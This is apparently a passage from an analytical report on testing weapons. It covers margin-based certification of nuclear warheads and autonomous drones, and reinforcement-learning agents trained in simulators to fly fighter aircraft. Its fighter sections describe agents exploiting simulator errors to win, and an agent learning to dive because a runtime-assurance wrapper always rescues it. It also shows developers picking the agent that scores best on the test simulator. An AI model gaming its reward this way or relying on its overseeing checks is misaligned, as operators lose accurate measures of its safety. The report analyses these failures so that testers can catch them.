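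Weapon testers could use the same approach alongside shots that the simulation predicts will be close, because a shot in supposedly safe conditions may reveal a type of failure missing from the simulation. But a robot arm can push a block again after every failure, whereas each such check on a missile uses up one of a few live shots, and most shots in those conditions will probably succeed.

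## Nuclear warheads certified without explosive tests

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so the laboratories responsible for its warheads have no live shots, while missile testers have only a few. The directors of three laboratories still have to tell the Secretary of Energy every year whether the warheads are safe and reliable, and whether testing needs to resume. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore are responsible for the nuclear explosive itself. Sandia is responsible for other parts, such as the electronics that fire the detonators, and can test many of them directly.

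In 2001 the laboratories began to use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). GAO reported in 2006 that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that oversees the laboratories, had endorsed QMU as its principal method for certifying warheads. Engineers using QMU work out how far each important quantity is from the point of failure, then compare that distance with the possible error in their estimates. They don't try to estimate how often a warhead would fail.

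### From a list of limits to a ratio

Conventional explosives in a warhead compress the plutonium in the first nuclear stage, the primary, whose explosion then sets off the secondary. Engineers list the steps in this sequence, choose a measurable quantity for each, and find the limit it must not cross. They call each check a performance gate. According to *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (Raboin, 2013), a guide for new practitioners at Livermore, a typical warhead has about 100 functional requirements, and 500 or more parameters can affect them.

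Many of the limits are sharp thresholds. In *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) compare them to the minimum spark a petrol engine needs. If the spark is too weak, the fuel doesn't burn, but above a certain strength a stronger spark makes almost no difference. The report is a review by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government.

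A detonator provides a simple example, which comes from the National Academies' *Overview*, the opening chapter of an evaluation of QMU that Congress requested and the Academies published in 2008. The detonator needs 100 volts, give or take 5. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin *M* is the distance between the expected value and the limit, and the uncertainty *U* is the sum of the two possible errors:

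*M* = 150 − 100 = 50 V

*U* = 10 + 5 = 15 V

*M*/*U* = 3.3

A ratio above 1 means that even the lowest credible firing voltage, 140 V, exceeds the highest credible requirement, 105 V. Goodwin, a head of weapons work at Livermore, and Juzaitis, a head of weapons work at Los Alamos, wrote in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2006) that confidence depends on the ratio being significantly above 1 for every critical item. Raboin treats a ratio above 3 as high confidence and recommends further analysis if it is below 2.

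The extra room protects against errors that *U* omits. For example, the engineers might not know that detonators from a new supplier sometimes need more voltage than the old ones.

| Extra voltage that may be needed | Correct *U* | Ratio the engineers report | Correct ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 V | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Up to 20 V | 35 V | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Up to 40 V | 55 V | 3.3 | 0.9 |

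The gate can tolerate an omitted error of up to *M* − *U*, or 35 V. Beyond that, some detonators may fail even though the reported ratio is still 3.3. Engineers could discover a detonator error by testing a batch from the new supplier. They have no equivalent test for the primary's yield, so an omitted error there could remain hidden for decades.

Raboin's rule is to calculate the ratio for the worst conditions that the warhead might be exposed to between storage and its target. For many parts, the worst conditions are great age and low temperature, which the laboratories call "old and cold".

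### What the ratio leaves out

Converting *M*/*U* into a failure probability requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. If *U* is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, a ratio of 3 corresponds to a failure probability of 0.13%. JASON warned that the real distribution may have long tails, for example because a part is broken. If the distribution is Lorentzian, a bell-shaped curve with much longer tails, and *U* is its half-width, a ratio of 3 corresponds to a failure probability of 10%. Lowering that to 0.13% would take a ratio of about 236.

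Small changes in the ratio can matter too. In one of Raboin's examples, increasing the two uncertainties by 10% and 20% reduces the ratio by 13%, from 3.5 to 3.1. Under a normal distribution, that would make failure about five times as likely.

A list of good ratios also doesn't give the reliability of the whole warhead. If 100 gates each had a ratio of 3, with independent and normally distributed errors, the chance of at least one failing would be about 13%. In practice the gates may affect one another, because a primary that only just passes one gate may deliver less to the next. An NNSA review in 2004 concluded that the laboratories had not shown that they could calculate the overall probability of success, even in principle.

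Raboin explains that there are too few test data to measure the reliability of the nuclear explosive, and that there were too few even before testing stopped. The laboratories therefore simply assert a value of 1.0 for this part when they report a warhead's reliability to the Pentagon. They have enough test data to calculate a figure for the electrical parts.

The ratio also combines variation between individual weapons with errors that affect every weapon, as a shared fault would in missile-defence interceptors. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, another chapter of the evaluation, gives a hypothetical example. If 10% of the weapons will fail because manufacturing varies, using two raises the chance of at least one success to 99%. The chance stays at 90% if the risk is a 10% probability that all of them will fail because scientists have misjudged a property of the material.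 The Academies suggested reporting the two kinds of uncertainty separately, as analysts of nuclear power plant accidents do.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

To estimate *U*, analysts run a simulation of the warhead many times with slightly different inputs, such as the mass of a part or the strength of a material, and record how much the results vary. The estimate depends on which inputs they change, and the National Academies noted that adding more uncertain inputs would almost certainly widen the spread. This procedure also can't reveal physics that is missing from the simulation, because every run leaves it out.

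Only experiments can measure that kind of error, and the most valuable ones are the explosive tests from before 1992. The United States carried out more than 1,000, but they covered many different designs, and JASON judged that there were too few tests of any particular weapon and function to support statistical analysis. Instruments mostly recorded overall results such as the yields of the primary and secondary. Designers rarely tested a weapon at the edge of failure, so the tests provide little direct evidence of where the cliffs are.

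The laboratories have also used this archive to adjust their simulations. In 2008 the simulations contained four "knobs", parameters that analysts set to match past tests because they didn't fully understand the physics. The National Academies called the knobs, taken together, the largest gap in the scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion. The laboratories estimated a simulation's overall error by comparing its results with test data, often after setting the knobs to fit a chosen set of tests. If both steps use the same tests, the comparison will underestimate the error. For this reason, the Pentagon's accreditation rules forbid using the same data to fit and to validate a simulation.

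Experiments without a nuclear explosion supply new data. In subcritical experiments, scientists compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. To find out which of several competing models is correct, JASON also suggested using gas guns, the Omega laser and the Z machine, which produces extreme conditions with electrical pulses. In 2005 it advised against waiting for the National Ignition Facility, a larger laser, because the staff there would be busy trying to start a fusion burn by 2010. All such experiments reproduce only a small part of the conditions in a nuclear explosion.

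Disagreement between Los Alamos and Livermore can also reveal errors, since at least one laboratory must be wrong when they get different answers for the same warhead. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because both rely on the same archive and much of the same physics. Los Alamos concentrated on varying the inputs for one weapon at a time, while Livermore tried to explain the tests of many different primaries with a single model. Livermore's approach is harder, but it gives some information about errors in the model itself.

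The laboratory team responsible for a warhead also submits its annual assessment to a "red team" that includes members from the other laboratories. Goodwin and Juzaitis wanted red teams to be free to question everything and do their own analysis. An advisory group to US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, also reviews the results, but its members include retired weapons designers. The National Academies concluded that complete outsiders could review the approach but not repeat the analysis, because most people with the necessary expertise work in the weapons laboratories.

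The list of gates may still be incomplete. Raboin considers an unrecognised failure mode the most serious unknown in QMU, because engineers would then calculate ratios for the wrong problem. JASON was less worried, arguing that designers already understood nearly everything about their weapons at least qualitatively, and that worrying about "unknown unknowns" could block any approach except new explosive tests. Goodwin and Juzaitis, however, expected a major surprise in the stockpile every few years.

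JASON suggested a way to measure how often experts are wrong. From informal conversations, it estimated that about 24 of nearly 1,200 American nuclear tests, or 2%, had surprised their planners, either by failing to give the expected yield or by giving a yield when none was expected. It thought the rate for stockpiled warheads was probably lower, because designers had tested and analysed them more carefully. However, designers learned from each surprise, and their successors no longer have explosive tests to correct them.

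### The reviews and the laboratories' replies

In 2005, JASON judged QMU "highly promising" but unfinished. For most of the failure modes it examined, *M*/*U* was between 2 and 10. One component had an unsatisfactory ratio, so the laboratory changed the design, which slightly lowered the ratio elsewhere. This is good evidence that the method helps engineers decide which parts of a design to work on, but not that the ratios are accurate, which only an explosive test of the full design could show directly.

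JASON also found that managers, designers and statisticians disagreed about what QMU was. Some designers regarded statistics as central to it, while others feared that simulation would replace their judgment. JASON asked the heads of weapons work at Livermore and Los Alamos to write a new, authoritative definition. Livermore issued a paper by Goodwin and Juzaitis in 2006, but its text described a fiscal 2003 workshop as a future event, so it was not the new definition. Sandia published its own accounts in *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Pilch, Trucano and Helton, 2006) and *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties* (Diegert, Klenke and colleagues, 2007).

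The National Academies called QMU "a sound and valuable framework" in 2008, but found that the laboratories still used inconsistent definitions. According to the National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*, Sandia and Livermore defined *U* as one standard deviation in the 2007 assessment, while Los Alamos used two. Los Alamos also set the primary's minimum yield at the level that gives more than 80% of the total yield, and Livermore used more than 90%.

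Such differences can change the ratio greatly. Analysts may add the uncertainties, as in the detonator example, or combine independent ones by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, as Raboin does. JASON also subtracted *U* from the margin before calculating the ratio. If the 10 V and 5 V in the example are standard deviations, the same detonator has four different ratios.

| Definition | *M*/*U* |
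| --- | --- |
| One standard deviation, uncertainties added | 3.3 |
| One standard deviation, square root of the sum of squares | 4.5 |
| Two standard deviations, uncertainties added | 1.7 |
| One standard deviation, added, with *U* already subtracted from *M* | 2.3 |

Under Raboin's rule, a ratio of 1.7 would call for further analysis, while 4.5 would give high confidence. An official comparing warheads from two laboratories therefore needs to know how each laboratory calculated its figures.

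The laboratories had also made limited use of the method. The National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* reports that in 2007 they used it explicitly for only one performance measure per warhead, the yield of the primary compared with the minimum needed to set off the secondary. A Sandia representative said the laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized". Still, Los Alamos's analysis of the W88 warhead led to two changes that should increase its margin, which is small because the designers wanted a high yield for the warhead's weight.

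Officials accepted some of the criticism and disputed the rest. Laboratory managers told JASON that NNSA's 2004 review was partly misinformed because it treated QMU as a form of statistics and included little about margins. After GAO recommended in 2006 that the three laboratories agree on a technical approach, NNSA replied that GAO had not given it credit for its success with QMU, but agreed that it needed to manage the work better. The laboratories told the National Academies that they had set up a joint group to agree on definitions and that each was drafting guidance. By 2013, Raboin was describing one standard deviation as customary, at least at Livermore.

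Congress also wanted to know whether QMU could certify a new warhead that nobody had exploded. The National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, said in the *Summary* of its 2008 evaluation that this is possible in principle if the design is "sufficiently 'close'" to designs already tested and the method matures. The Council did not define "close" numerically and asked the laboratories to look for ways to measure it. Congress denied funding for the new warhead for fiscal 2008.

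### The argument over new tests

President Trump reopened the question of testing in October 2025, when he ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries (Lewis and Stein, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, podcast episode, 2025). The order was confusing because the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads. Some people thought it meant nuclear explosions and others missile flights, and later statements from the Vice President and the Secretary of Defense did not settle the matter. According to MK.ru's *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026), Trump said that Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were testing, and that he did not want the United States to be the only country that wasn't.

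The technical case for new tests is that QMU accounts only for the errors the laboratories include in *U*, while an explosion would also reveal errors they had left out. NNSA has also argued that each refurbishment adds small changes, so warheads gradually depart from the tested designs. But JASON thought that even if testing resumed, the archive would never become large enough for confident statistical analysis. A few successful explosions would bound the failure rate only as tightly as a few successful missile shots. A test close to a suspected cliff could be much more informative, because it might show where the cliff is.

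There is also a strategic argument against testing. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and gain a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

On 30 September 2026 NNSA (2026) announced an underground chemical explosion in Nevada, intended to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. Engineers set off the charge in a large cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, linked the experiment to China's alleged secret nuclear tests of this kind. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* later reported that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

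### Physical margins in an autonomous weapon

Testers could use QMU for the parts of an autonomous weapon that depend on continuous physical quantities. The table gives invented figures for a drone that flies to an area, searches for a target and attacks it unless an operator tells it to stop.

| Quantity | Expected value | Limit | *M* | *U* | *M*/*U* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeker signal above noise | 18 dB | At least 10 dB | 8 dB | 2.5 dB | 3.2 |
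| Navigation drift on arrival | 60 m | At most 150 m | 90 m | 27 m | 3.3 |
| Time left when the abort command arrives | 4.0 s | At least 1.2 s | 2.8 s | 1.4 s | 2.0 |

The abort function has the lowest ratio, so the programme should investigate it first. Engineers could increase the margin by making the drone turn away faster, or reduce the uncertainty by measuring the delay in the radio link more often. Twenty successful shots would not have identified the abort function as the weakest of the three.

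Measuring margins also gets more evidence from each live shot. Twenty shots without a failure put an upper bound of 13.9% on the failure rate, but they also provide twenty measurements of navigation drift. If the drift follows a normal distribution and the limit lies 3.3 sample standard deviations above the average, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of flights will exceed the limit. According to Raboin, American aviation rules require the same 99% reliability and 95% confidence for the strength of materials in critical aircraft parts. The drift result covers only one way of failing, in conditions like those of the twenty flights, and it depends on the assumed distribution holding in the tail, where twenty flights provide no data.

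Testers of autonomous weapons have an advantage over the nuclear laboratories because they can use bench tests to find the conditions under which a weapon abruptly fails. They can dim a simulated target until the seeker loses it, or delay the abort command until the drone can no longer turn away in time. Repeating these tests a few hundred times would locate each limit accurately without using up any weapons.

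QMU is well suited to problems like Patriot's clock error in 1991. The margin shrank steadily the longer the battery ran, so an engineer who tracked it could have predicted when it would reach zero, provided someone had already put the clock on the list of quantities to check.

### Where the method strains

Recognition software doesn't have a single cliff whose distance anyone can measure. Suppose a classifier, software that sorts objects into categories, scores each object from 0 to 1 for "patrol boat", and the weapon attacks when the score exceeds 0.90. In live trials against a target that represents a patrol boat, the score averages 0.97 and varies by 0.01, so *M*/*U* is 7. The score measures how strongly the software favours an answer, not whether the answer is right. If the classifier also gives 0.97 to a certain type of fishing boat, the ratio is again 7 and the weapon will attack the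 fishing boat.

A classifier can also change its answer after a small change in the image. Raboin advises choosing a quantity close to the cause of failure, such as the stress in a part that might break. But an image contains thousands or millions of values, and the change that flips the answer may be a combination of them that no engineer would think to measure. JASON heard that warhead simulations begin to behave chaotically near a cliff. Testers could look for similar instability in a classifier by making small random changes to an image and checking whether the answer flips. A flip would show that the software is unreliable for that image, but even after a thousand changes without one, an untried change might still flip the answer.

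It may be better to set margins on the conditions in which the software operates. For example, testers could require the target to fill a minimum number of pixels and have a minimum contrast, then calculate *M*/*U* for each. This would keep the weapon within conditions where the classifier did well in tests, but it would not help with an object missing from those tests.

Most autonomous weapons also have no archive of full-scale tests like the one for warheads. If 2% of live shots surprised the experts, as JASON estimated for nuclear tests, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no surprises in twenty shots. At the same rate, though, the Navy's 193 torpedo firings with one software version would produce about four surprises, which engineers could study and add to their list of failure modes.

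Frequent software updates can make even a good test archive less relevant. Nuclear laboratories worry about small changes that accumulate over decades, whereas retraining a classifier for an afternoon may alter its behaviour on every image. After each update, testers would have to judge how close the new version is to a tested one, as laboratories do with warheads. This is harder for a classifier, because two versions that agree on every test image may disagree on the next. The margins for the seeker's signal and for navigation can remain valid after an update that doesn't affect those functions, but testers would have to evaluate the classifier again.

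QMU also assumes that nobody is trying to make the errors bounded by *U* worse. Warhead designers do allow for one enemy action, a nuclear explosion close to the warhead, but an enemy can't change how much voltage a detonator needs. A drone's seeker, however, can be jammed. If jamming raises the noise by 3 dB, the seeker's margin falls from 8 to 5 dB and its ratio from 3.2 to 2.0. If the noise rises by 6 dB, the ratio falls to 0.8. Testers should therefore report the ratio for each strength of jamming, since any single value would depend on a guess about how strongly the enemy will jam.

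## Fighter aircraft flown by agents trained in simulation

A software agent learns to fly a fighter aircraft inside a simulator through reinforcement learning, which trains it to take whatever actions earn the highest reward there. An error in the simulator can therefore become part of how the agent flies, whereas a warhead behaves the same way whatever simulation its laboratory uses.

The main American example is Air Combat Evolution, a programme begun in 2019 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon. The programme's agents have manoeuvred against other aircraft without firing real weapons, but DARPA intends later agents to fly uncrewed combat aircraft.

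### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which agents from competing teams flew simulated F-16s against each other. The winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Lockheed Martin's agent came second. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports that this agent switched between several learned policies, each specialised for one aspect of a fight, and beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. The contest may have favoured the agents, because they had practised only in the simulated aircraft while the pilots brought habits from the real one.

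The agents first flew a real aircraft in December 2022. It was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other types of aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four organisations flew their agents on it over several days, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. The programme had skipped a planned phase with smaller aircraft, which saved at least a year. Its manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were to be expected. The announcement doesn't give the size or cause of the differences, so it's unclear whether any agent had been relying on a simulator error.

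By September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 flights for the programme, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and had flown against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, says the testers began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler doesn't say who won the dogfights. Safety pilots on board could have disengaged the agent during the dogfights but never had to.

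| Date | Aircraft | Opponent | Published amount of flying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Other agents and a human pilot | None |
| December 2022 to September 2023 | X-62A | Simulated aircraft, then a crewed F-16 | 21 flights |
| April 2026 | X-62A | Live T-38 jet | 8 flights, 27 intercepts |
| July 2026 | Modified F-16 | Not stated | Not stated |

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the 21 flights, so the flights did not all test the same software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports three test periods with almost daily reprogramming of the agents. If the software had stayed the same and no flight had needed the safety pilot, 21 flights would put an upper bound of 13.3% on the share of flights that need the safety pilot. If the final version made only three flights, the bound for that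 version would be 63%. Each flight included many test points, but these aren't independent, so they don't lower the bounds.

The flights also avoided much of what makes air combat difficult. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors or face contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The paper calls the current way of assessing such agents slow because teams must go through software simulation and then hardware-in-the-loop simulation before flying.

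Testers filled one of these gaps in April 2026. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that an agent had used an operational sensor, an infrared pod, to intercept a live T-38 in a test called HAVE HEAT. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* explains that the agent responded to the pod's live output instead of simulated data. That matters because a real infrared track may jump or drop out in ways that a simulated one doesn't. The published count of 27 covers completed intercepts, and the number attempted wasn't given. If the testers attempted only those 27, the upper bound on the failure rate against similar targets would be 10.5%.

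### Learning the simulator's mistakes

Suppose a simulator for an uncrewed fighter uses a table that gives the drag for each angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The table stops at 20 degrees because nobody had measurements for steeper angles, so the program uses the 20-degree value for all of them. In a tight turn that takes the wing past 20 degrees, the real aircraft would lose speed quickly, while the simulated one would lose hardly any.

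If a simulator lets an aircraft turn more tightly at high angles of attack than the real one can, human pilots may never notice, because they seldom fly at those angles. But an agent rewarded for getting behind its opponent will eventually try the tight turns, find that they work, and use them in most fights.

| Tactic | Fights won in the simulator | Fights won in the real aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
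| Ordinary turns | 70% | 70% |
| Turns beyond 20 degrees | 95% | 40% |

The agent chooses the second tactic because it works better in the simulator, and the programme reports a success rate of 95%. A million more simulated fights would confirm that figure to within about 0.05 percentage points. But the real aircraft would win 40% of its fights, fewer than if the agent had never discovered the tactic.

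Any simulation has errors, and for most weapons some make the weapon look better than it is and others make it look worse. An agent trained in simulation learns to exploit the first kind. For example, it learns to favour manoeuvres whose drag the simulator understates and to avoid useful ones whose drag the simulator exaggerates. Its simulated success rate is therefore likely to be too high, even when the simulator's errors average zero over the whole operational envelope.

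Ordinary validation can easily miss such an error. If turns beyond 20 degrees make up 1% of the conditions in the envelope, a hundred randomly chosen flight-test points have a 37% chance of including none of them. Even if one point included such a turn, the average agreement between simulation and flight would still look excellent.

### A second simulator

Testing the agent in the simulator that trained it, or in another that uses the same drag table, would repeat any error in that table. The test simulator should therefore be independent of the training simulator in code, data and ownership.

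The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends independent simulators owned by the government, to separate the evaluation from the developer's goals. But if the government's simulator uses the contractor's flight model, which may well be the most accurate one available, it will share any errors in that model. The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment, for instance, belongs to the government but depends on an aircraft model from Lockheed Martin.

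Full independence is expensive because someone has to build two flight models, preferably from different measurements. It can also make the simulators disagree for reasons unrelated to the agent. The guidebook notes that the game engines Unity and Unreal Engine calculate rotations differently. When an agent wins in one simulator and loses in the other, testers know that at least one simulator is wrong, but they may need a flight to find out which.

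The second simulator stays useful only if developers do not train their agents in it. They could also make it less useful by using its scores to choose between agents. If they submit fifty versions of an agent and keep the one with the highest score, they are likely to select one that happens to benefit from the second simulator's errors.

### Randomised physics

Developers can also vary the simulator from one fight to the next. The Department of Defense's guidebook calls this automatic domain randomization, a machine learning method that testers can use too. A program changes features of the environment and the simulated aircraft, such as weather, terrain, sensor noise and control limits. An agent that has to win in many slightly different versions of the simulator is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one version.

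The range of variation has to include the true value. If engineers multiply every drag value by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2, but the real drag in tight turns is 2.5 times the table's value, the agent will still learn the bad tactic. According to the guidebook, setting realistic ranges requires expert knowledge of the subject. In this example, the experts would have to suspect that the table was wrong beyond 20 degrees, and then they could simply correct it.

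The outcome also depends on how often the simulator uses the true value. Suppose it uses realistic drag in a tenth of the fights and the faulty table in the rest, and the agent can't tell which applies. The tight turns then win 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5% of fights, still better than 70%. The agent drops the tactic only if realistic drag applies in more than about 45% of fights. Developers could instead reward the agent for its worst result across all the variations, but this tends to produce a cautious agent that performs less well because it guards against conditions that may never occur.

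Engineers could run the same test live on the X-62A. Because they can change how the aircraft handles, they could fly one agent with several sets of handling characteristics and see whether its tactics still work. This would test the agent against errors in the flight model but not errors in simulated sensors or opponents.

### Flights that developers never see

If every simulator has the same error, only flight data can reveal it. The agent's preference for the faulty region makes the error easier to find. If the agent makes tight turns in 60% of its fights, three live fights have a 94% chance of including at least one tight turn, compared with 63% for the hundred random test points. Testers should therefore validate the simulator in the conditions the agent chooses as well as those human planners choose.

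To do this, they start the simulator from the recorded state of the aircraft, feed it the agent's recorded commands and compare the two flight paths. In the example, the simulated aircraft would come out of the turn much faster than the real one. A small gap between the paths would support the simulator only in the conditions the agent had flown. A retrained agent may make different choices and find a different error in the simulator. The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI-enabled systems, DoDM 5000.101, warns that repeated training on the same inputs may produce different models, so even an agent retrained with unchanged settings would need new flights.

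Testers can't validate a corrected simulator with the same flight data developers used to correct it. In December 2022 the agents' developers worked with the testers, and DARPA valued the flights partly because they allowed rapid learning and changes. That's sensible in research, but an official evaluation needs some flights whose data developers never see. Even those data gradually lose their value, because developers learn a little about them each time testers announce that a version has failed against them.

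### Software that overrides the agent

Another remedy, runtime assurance, limits the consequences of anything wrong the agent may have learned. A separate program monitors the aircraft and takes control if the agent is about to break a fixed rule, such as a minimum altitude or a minimum distance from other aircraft. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes this program as a deterministic wrapper, meaning it always responds the same way to the same inputs. Engineers can usually check it much more thoroughly than they can check the agent.

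Human safety pilots can't always react in time to prevent a collision. If the aircraft in the X-62A dogfights closed at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. The simulated airline pilots in the ACAS X tests took five seconds to respond to their first warning. A collision rule for a dogfight therefore has to be in software or require the pilot to act well before the danger is obvious. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the Air Force Test Pilot School ran a second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, alongside the infrared tests in April 2026. AVweb reports that the programme evaluated safety rules and extra computing hardware meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators.

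The wrapper can enforce only rules that engineers can express in quantities the aircraft measures. It could stop an aircraft from leaving an assigned area, but enforcing a rule against attacking the wrong target would require a way to tell which target was wrong. The wrapper wouldn't help with the drag error either, because losing speed in a turn breaks no safety rule. The guidebook says that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge, and that the wrapper itself needs verification and validation.

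Testers also need to record every time the wrapper intervenes. Suppose the agent wins 90 of 100 fights, but the wrapper prevented a collision in 15 of them. Reporting only the 90% win rate would hide how often the agent flies dangerously. If developers train the agent with the wrapper switched on, it may even learn to dive at the ground, because in the simulator the wrapper always pulls the aircraft up in time.

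### VENOM and models that report their uncertainty

The X-62A is a single aircraft, so the Air Force and DARPA have also modified several ordinary F-16s under the VENOM project. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), a release from the military's media service, reports that the modified jets began flying in June 2026, after ground tests and simulation that started in 2024. An agent first controlled one of the jets in flight in July. A pilot sits in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) says the conversion kit controls the jet without changing its core software, which should make it easier to convert more aircraft.

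VENOM will supply the test aircraft for Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the DARPA programme that follows Air Combat Evolution. AIR moves from dogfights to battles between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. Its agents will fly crewed F-16s first and an uncrewed combat aircraft later. The work was continuing in August 2025, when DARPA exercised an $11.4 million option with the contractor STR, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence*.

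The move from dogfights to long-range combat makes simulator errors harder to find. In a dogfight, much depends on how the two aircraft fly, which flight recorders can measure. At long range, more depends on radar, jamming, missiles and guesses about what the enemy will do, and testers have little live data from real adversaries on any of these. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, said many hard questions remained about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

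DARPA's AIR programme aims partly to build simulations that estimate their own errors. *AIR*, its official page, lists "fast and accurate models that capture uncertainty and automatically improve with more data" as one of two technical areas. Such a model might predict that a radar will detect an aircraft at 60 km, give or take 15 km, instead of just 60 km.

One common way to produce that range is to train several models on the same measurements and see how far their predictions differ. In the drag example, five models fitted to flight data would agree up to 20 degrees, where they have data, and would probably spread apart at steeper angles. Developers can then subtract a penalty from the agent's reward wherever the spread is wide:

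adjusted reward = predicted reward − *k* × uncertainty

Suppose the models predict that tight turns will win 95% of fights, with an uncertainty of 30 percentage points, and that ordinary turns will win 70%, with an uncertainty of 3 points. If *k* is 1, the adjusted scores are 65 for tight turns and 67 for ordinary ones, so the agent chooses ordinary turns. If *k* is 0.5, the scores are 80 and 68.5, so it chooses tight turns. Developers still have to decide how much caution they want when they set *k*.

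The stated uncertainty can itself be wrong. If all five models contain the faulty drag table, their predictions beyond 20 degrees will be wrong in the same way, and the stated uncertainty will be low because they match. Using a fast model adds to the risk, because it is usually an approximation of a slower one and has further errors that the agent can exploit.

Testers can check the stated uncertainty against held-back flights. If a model gives 90% intervals, about 18 of 20 independent flight results should fall inside them. If testers reject the model when 15 or fewer do, they will wrongly reject a sound model about 4% of the time and catch one whose intervals contain only 70% of results about 76% of the time. Twenty flights are feasible for a fleet of test aircraft, but the check applies only to conditions like those flown. DARPA has published the programme's aims, but no figures on how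 well its models' stated uncertainty matches flight results appear to be public.

### The reality gap and the real-time limit

The Department of Defense's guidebook uses "reality gap" for what happens when a simulated environment fails to account for real-world uncertainties, interactions or the behaviour of cooperating agents. It says simulation works best as a complement to live tests and "should not be viewed as a replacement" for them. It also recommends that testers compare how much live and simulated results vary, as well as their averages. Comparing only averages would not reveal that an agent's winning margin is steady in the simulator but varies widely in flight.

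The guidebook describes another limit on how many simulated runs are possible. Developers may have optimised an aircraft's decision-making software to run only in real time, in which case speeding up the simulation may make it less realistic.

Suppose an agent needs 30 milliseconds to calculate each decision. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second travels 7.5 metres in that time. If the simulation runs ten times faster than real time but the agent calculates no faster, the simulated aircraft travels 75 metres before each decision takes effect, and the agent flies worse than it would in reality. Programmers can stop the simulated clock while the agent calculates, but the simulation will then miss any failure caused by a slow computer. Adding a fixed 30-millisecond delay is better, although the real delay may grow when many targets appear at once.

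One copy of the software would take nine and a half years to fly a million five-minute fights in real time. A thousand copies running in parallel would finish in three and a half days. That's practical if the software runs on ordinary computers, but much less so if each copy needs the aircraft's own hardware. Developers may be tempted to train and test a faster version, but the million simulated fights would then be evidence about that version and not the one they intend to field.

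### Outside the manual

The Pentagon's procedures for operational tests of AI don't yet cover these agents, because DoDM 5000.101 excludes reinforcement learning. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples with known answers, because the Department of Defense considers the test procedures for it the most mature. As of early October 2026, no update adding reinforcement learning appears to be public.

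The exclusion is understandable, because one of the manual's main safeguards, a set of test data that developers never see, doesn't suit an agent that flies. Testers can give a classifier stored images and mark its answers, but each maneuver a flying agent makes changes the inputs it receives next. It has to be tested in an environment that responds to its actions, so the nearest equivalent of an independent dataset is an independent simulator.

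The rule for simulations is that they must not be validated with the data used to build them. A similar rule for agents would forbid testing an agent in the simulator that trained it, or in one that shares the relevant code or measurements.

The 2025 guidebook covers all kinds of machine learning, but it offers recommendations for developmental tests, which come before operational ones. This matters little while the agents fly only in research programmes with a pilot on board. It will matter more if an uncrewed fighter uses supervised learning to recognise targets and reinforcement learning to manoeuvre, because the current manual would apply to the recognition software but not to the agent that controls where the aircraft flies.

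## Simulating an enemy who adapts

An agent that has learned to beat every opponent in its simulator will face real opponents who change their tactics in response. In the war in Ukraine, for example, Russian jamming cut the accuracy of several American guided weapons within months of their arrival.

The best-documented case is Excalibur, a 155 mm artillery shell that steers itself to coordinates the crew enters before firing. It doesn't choose its target, so it isn't an autonomous weapon. It estimates its position with motion sensors and corrects the estimate with signals from GPS satellites. A jammer can drown out those signals with noise or spoof them by sending false ones.

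### What jamming did to Excalibur

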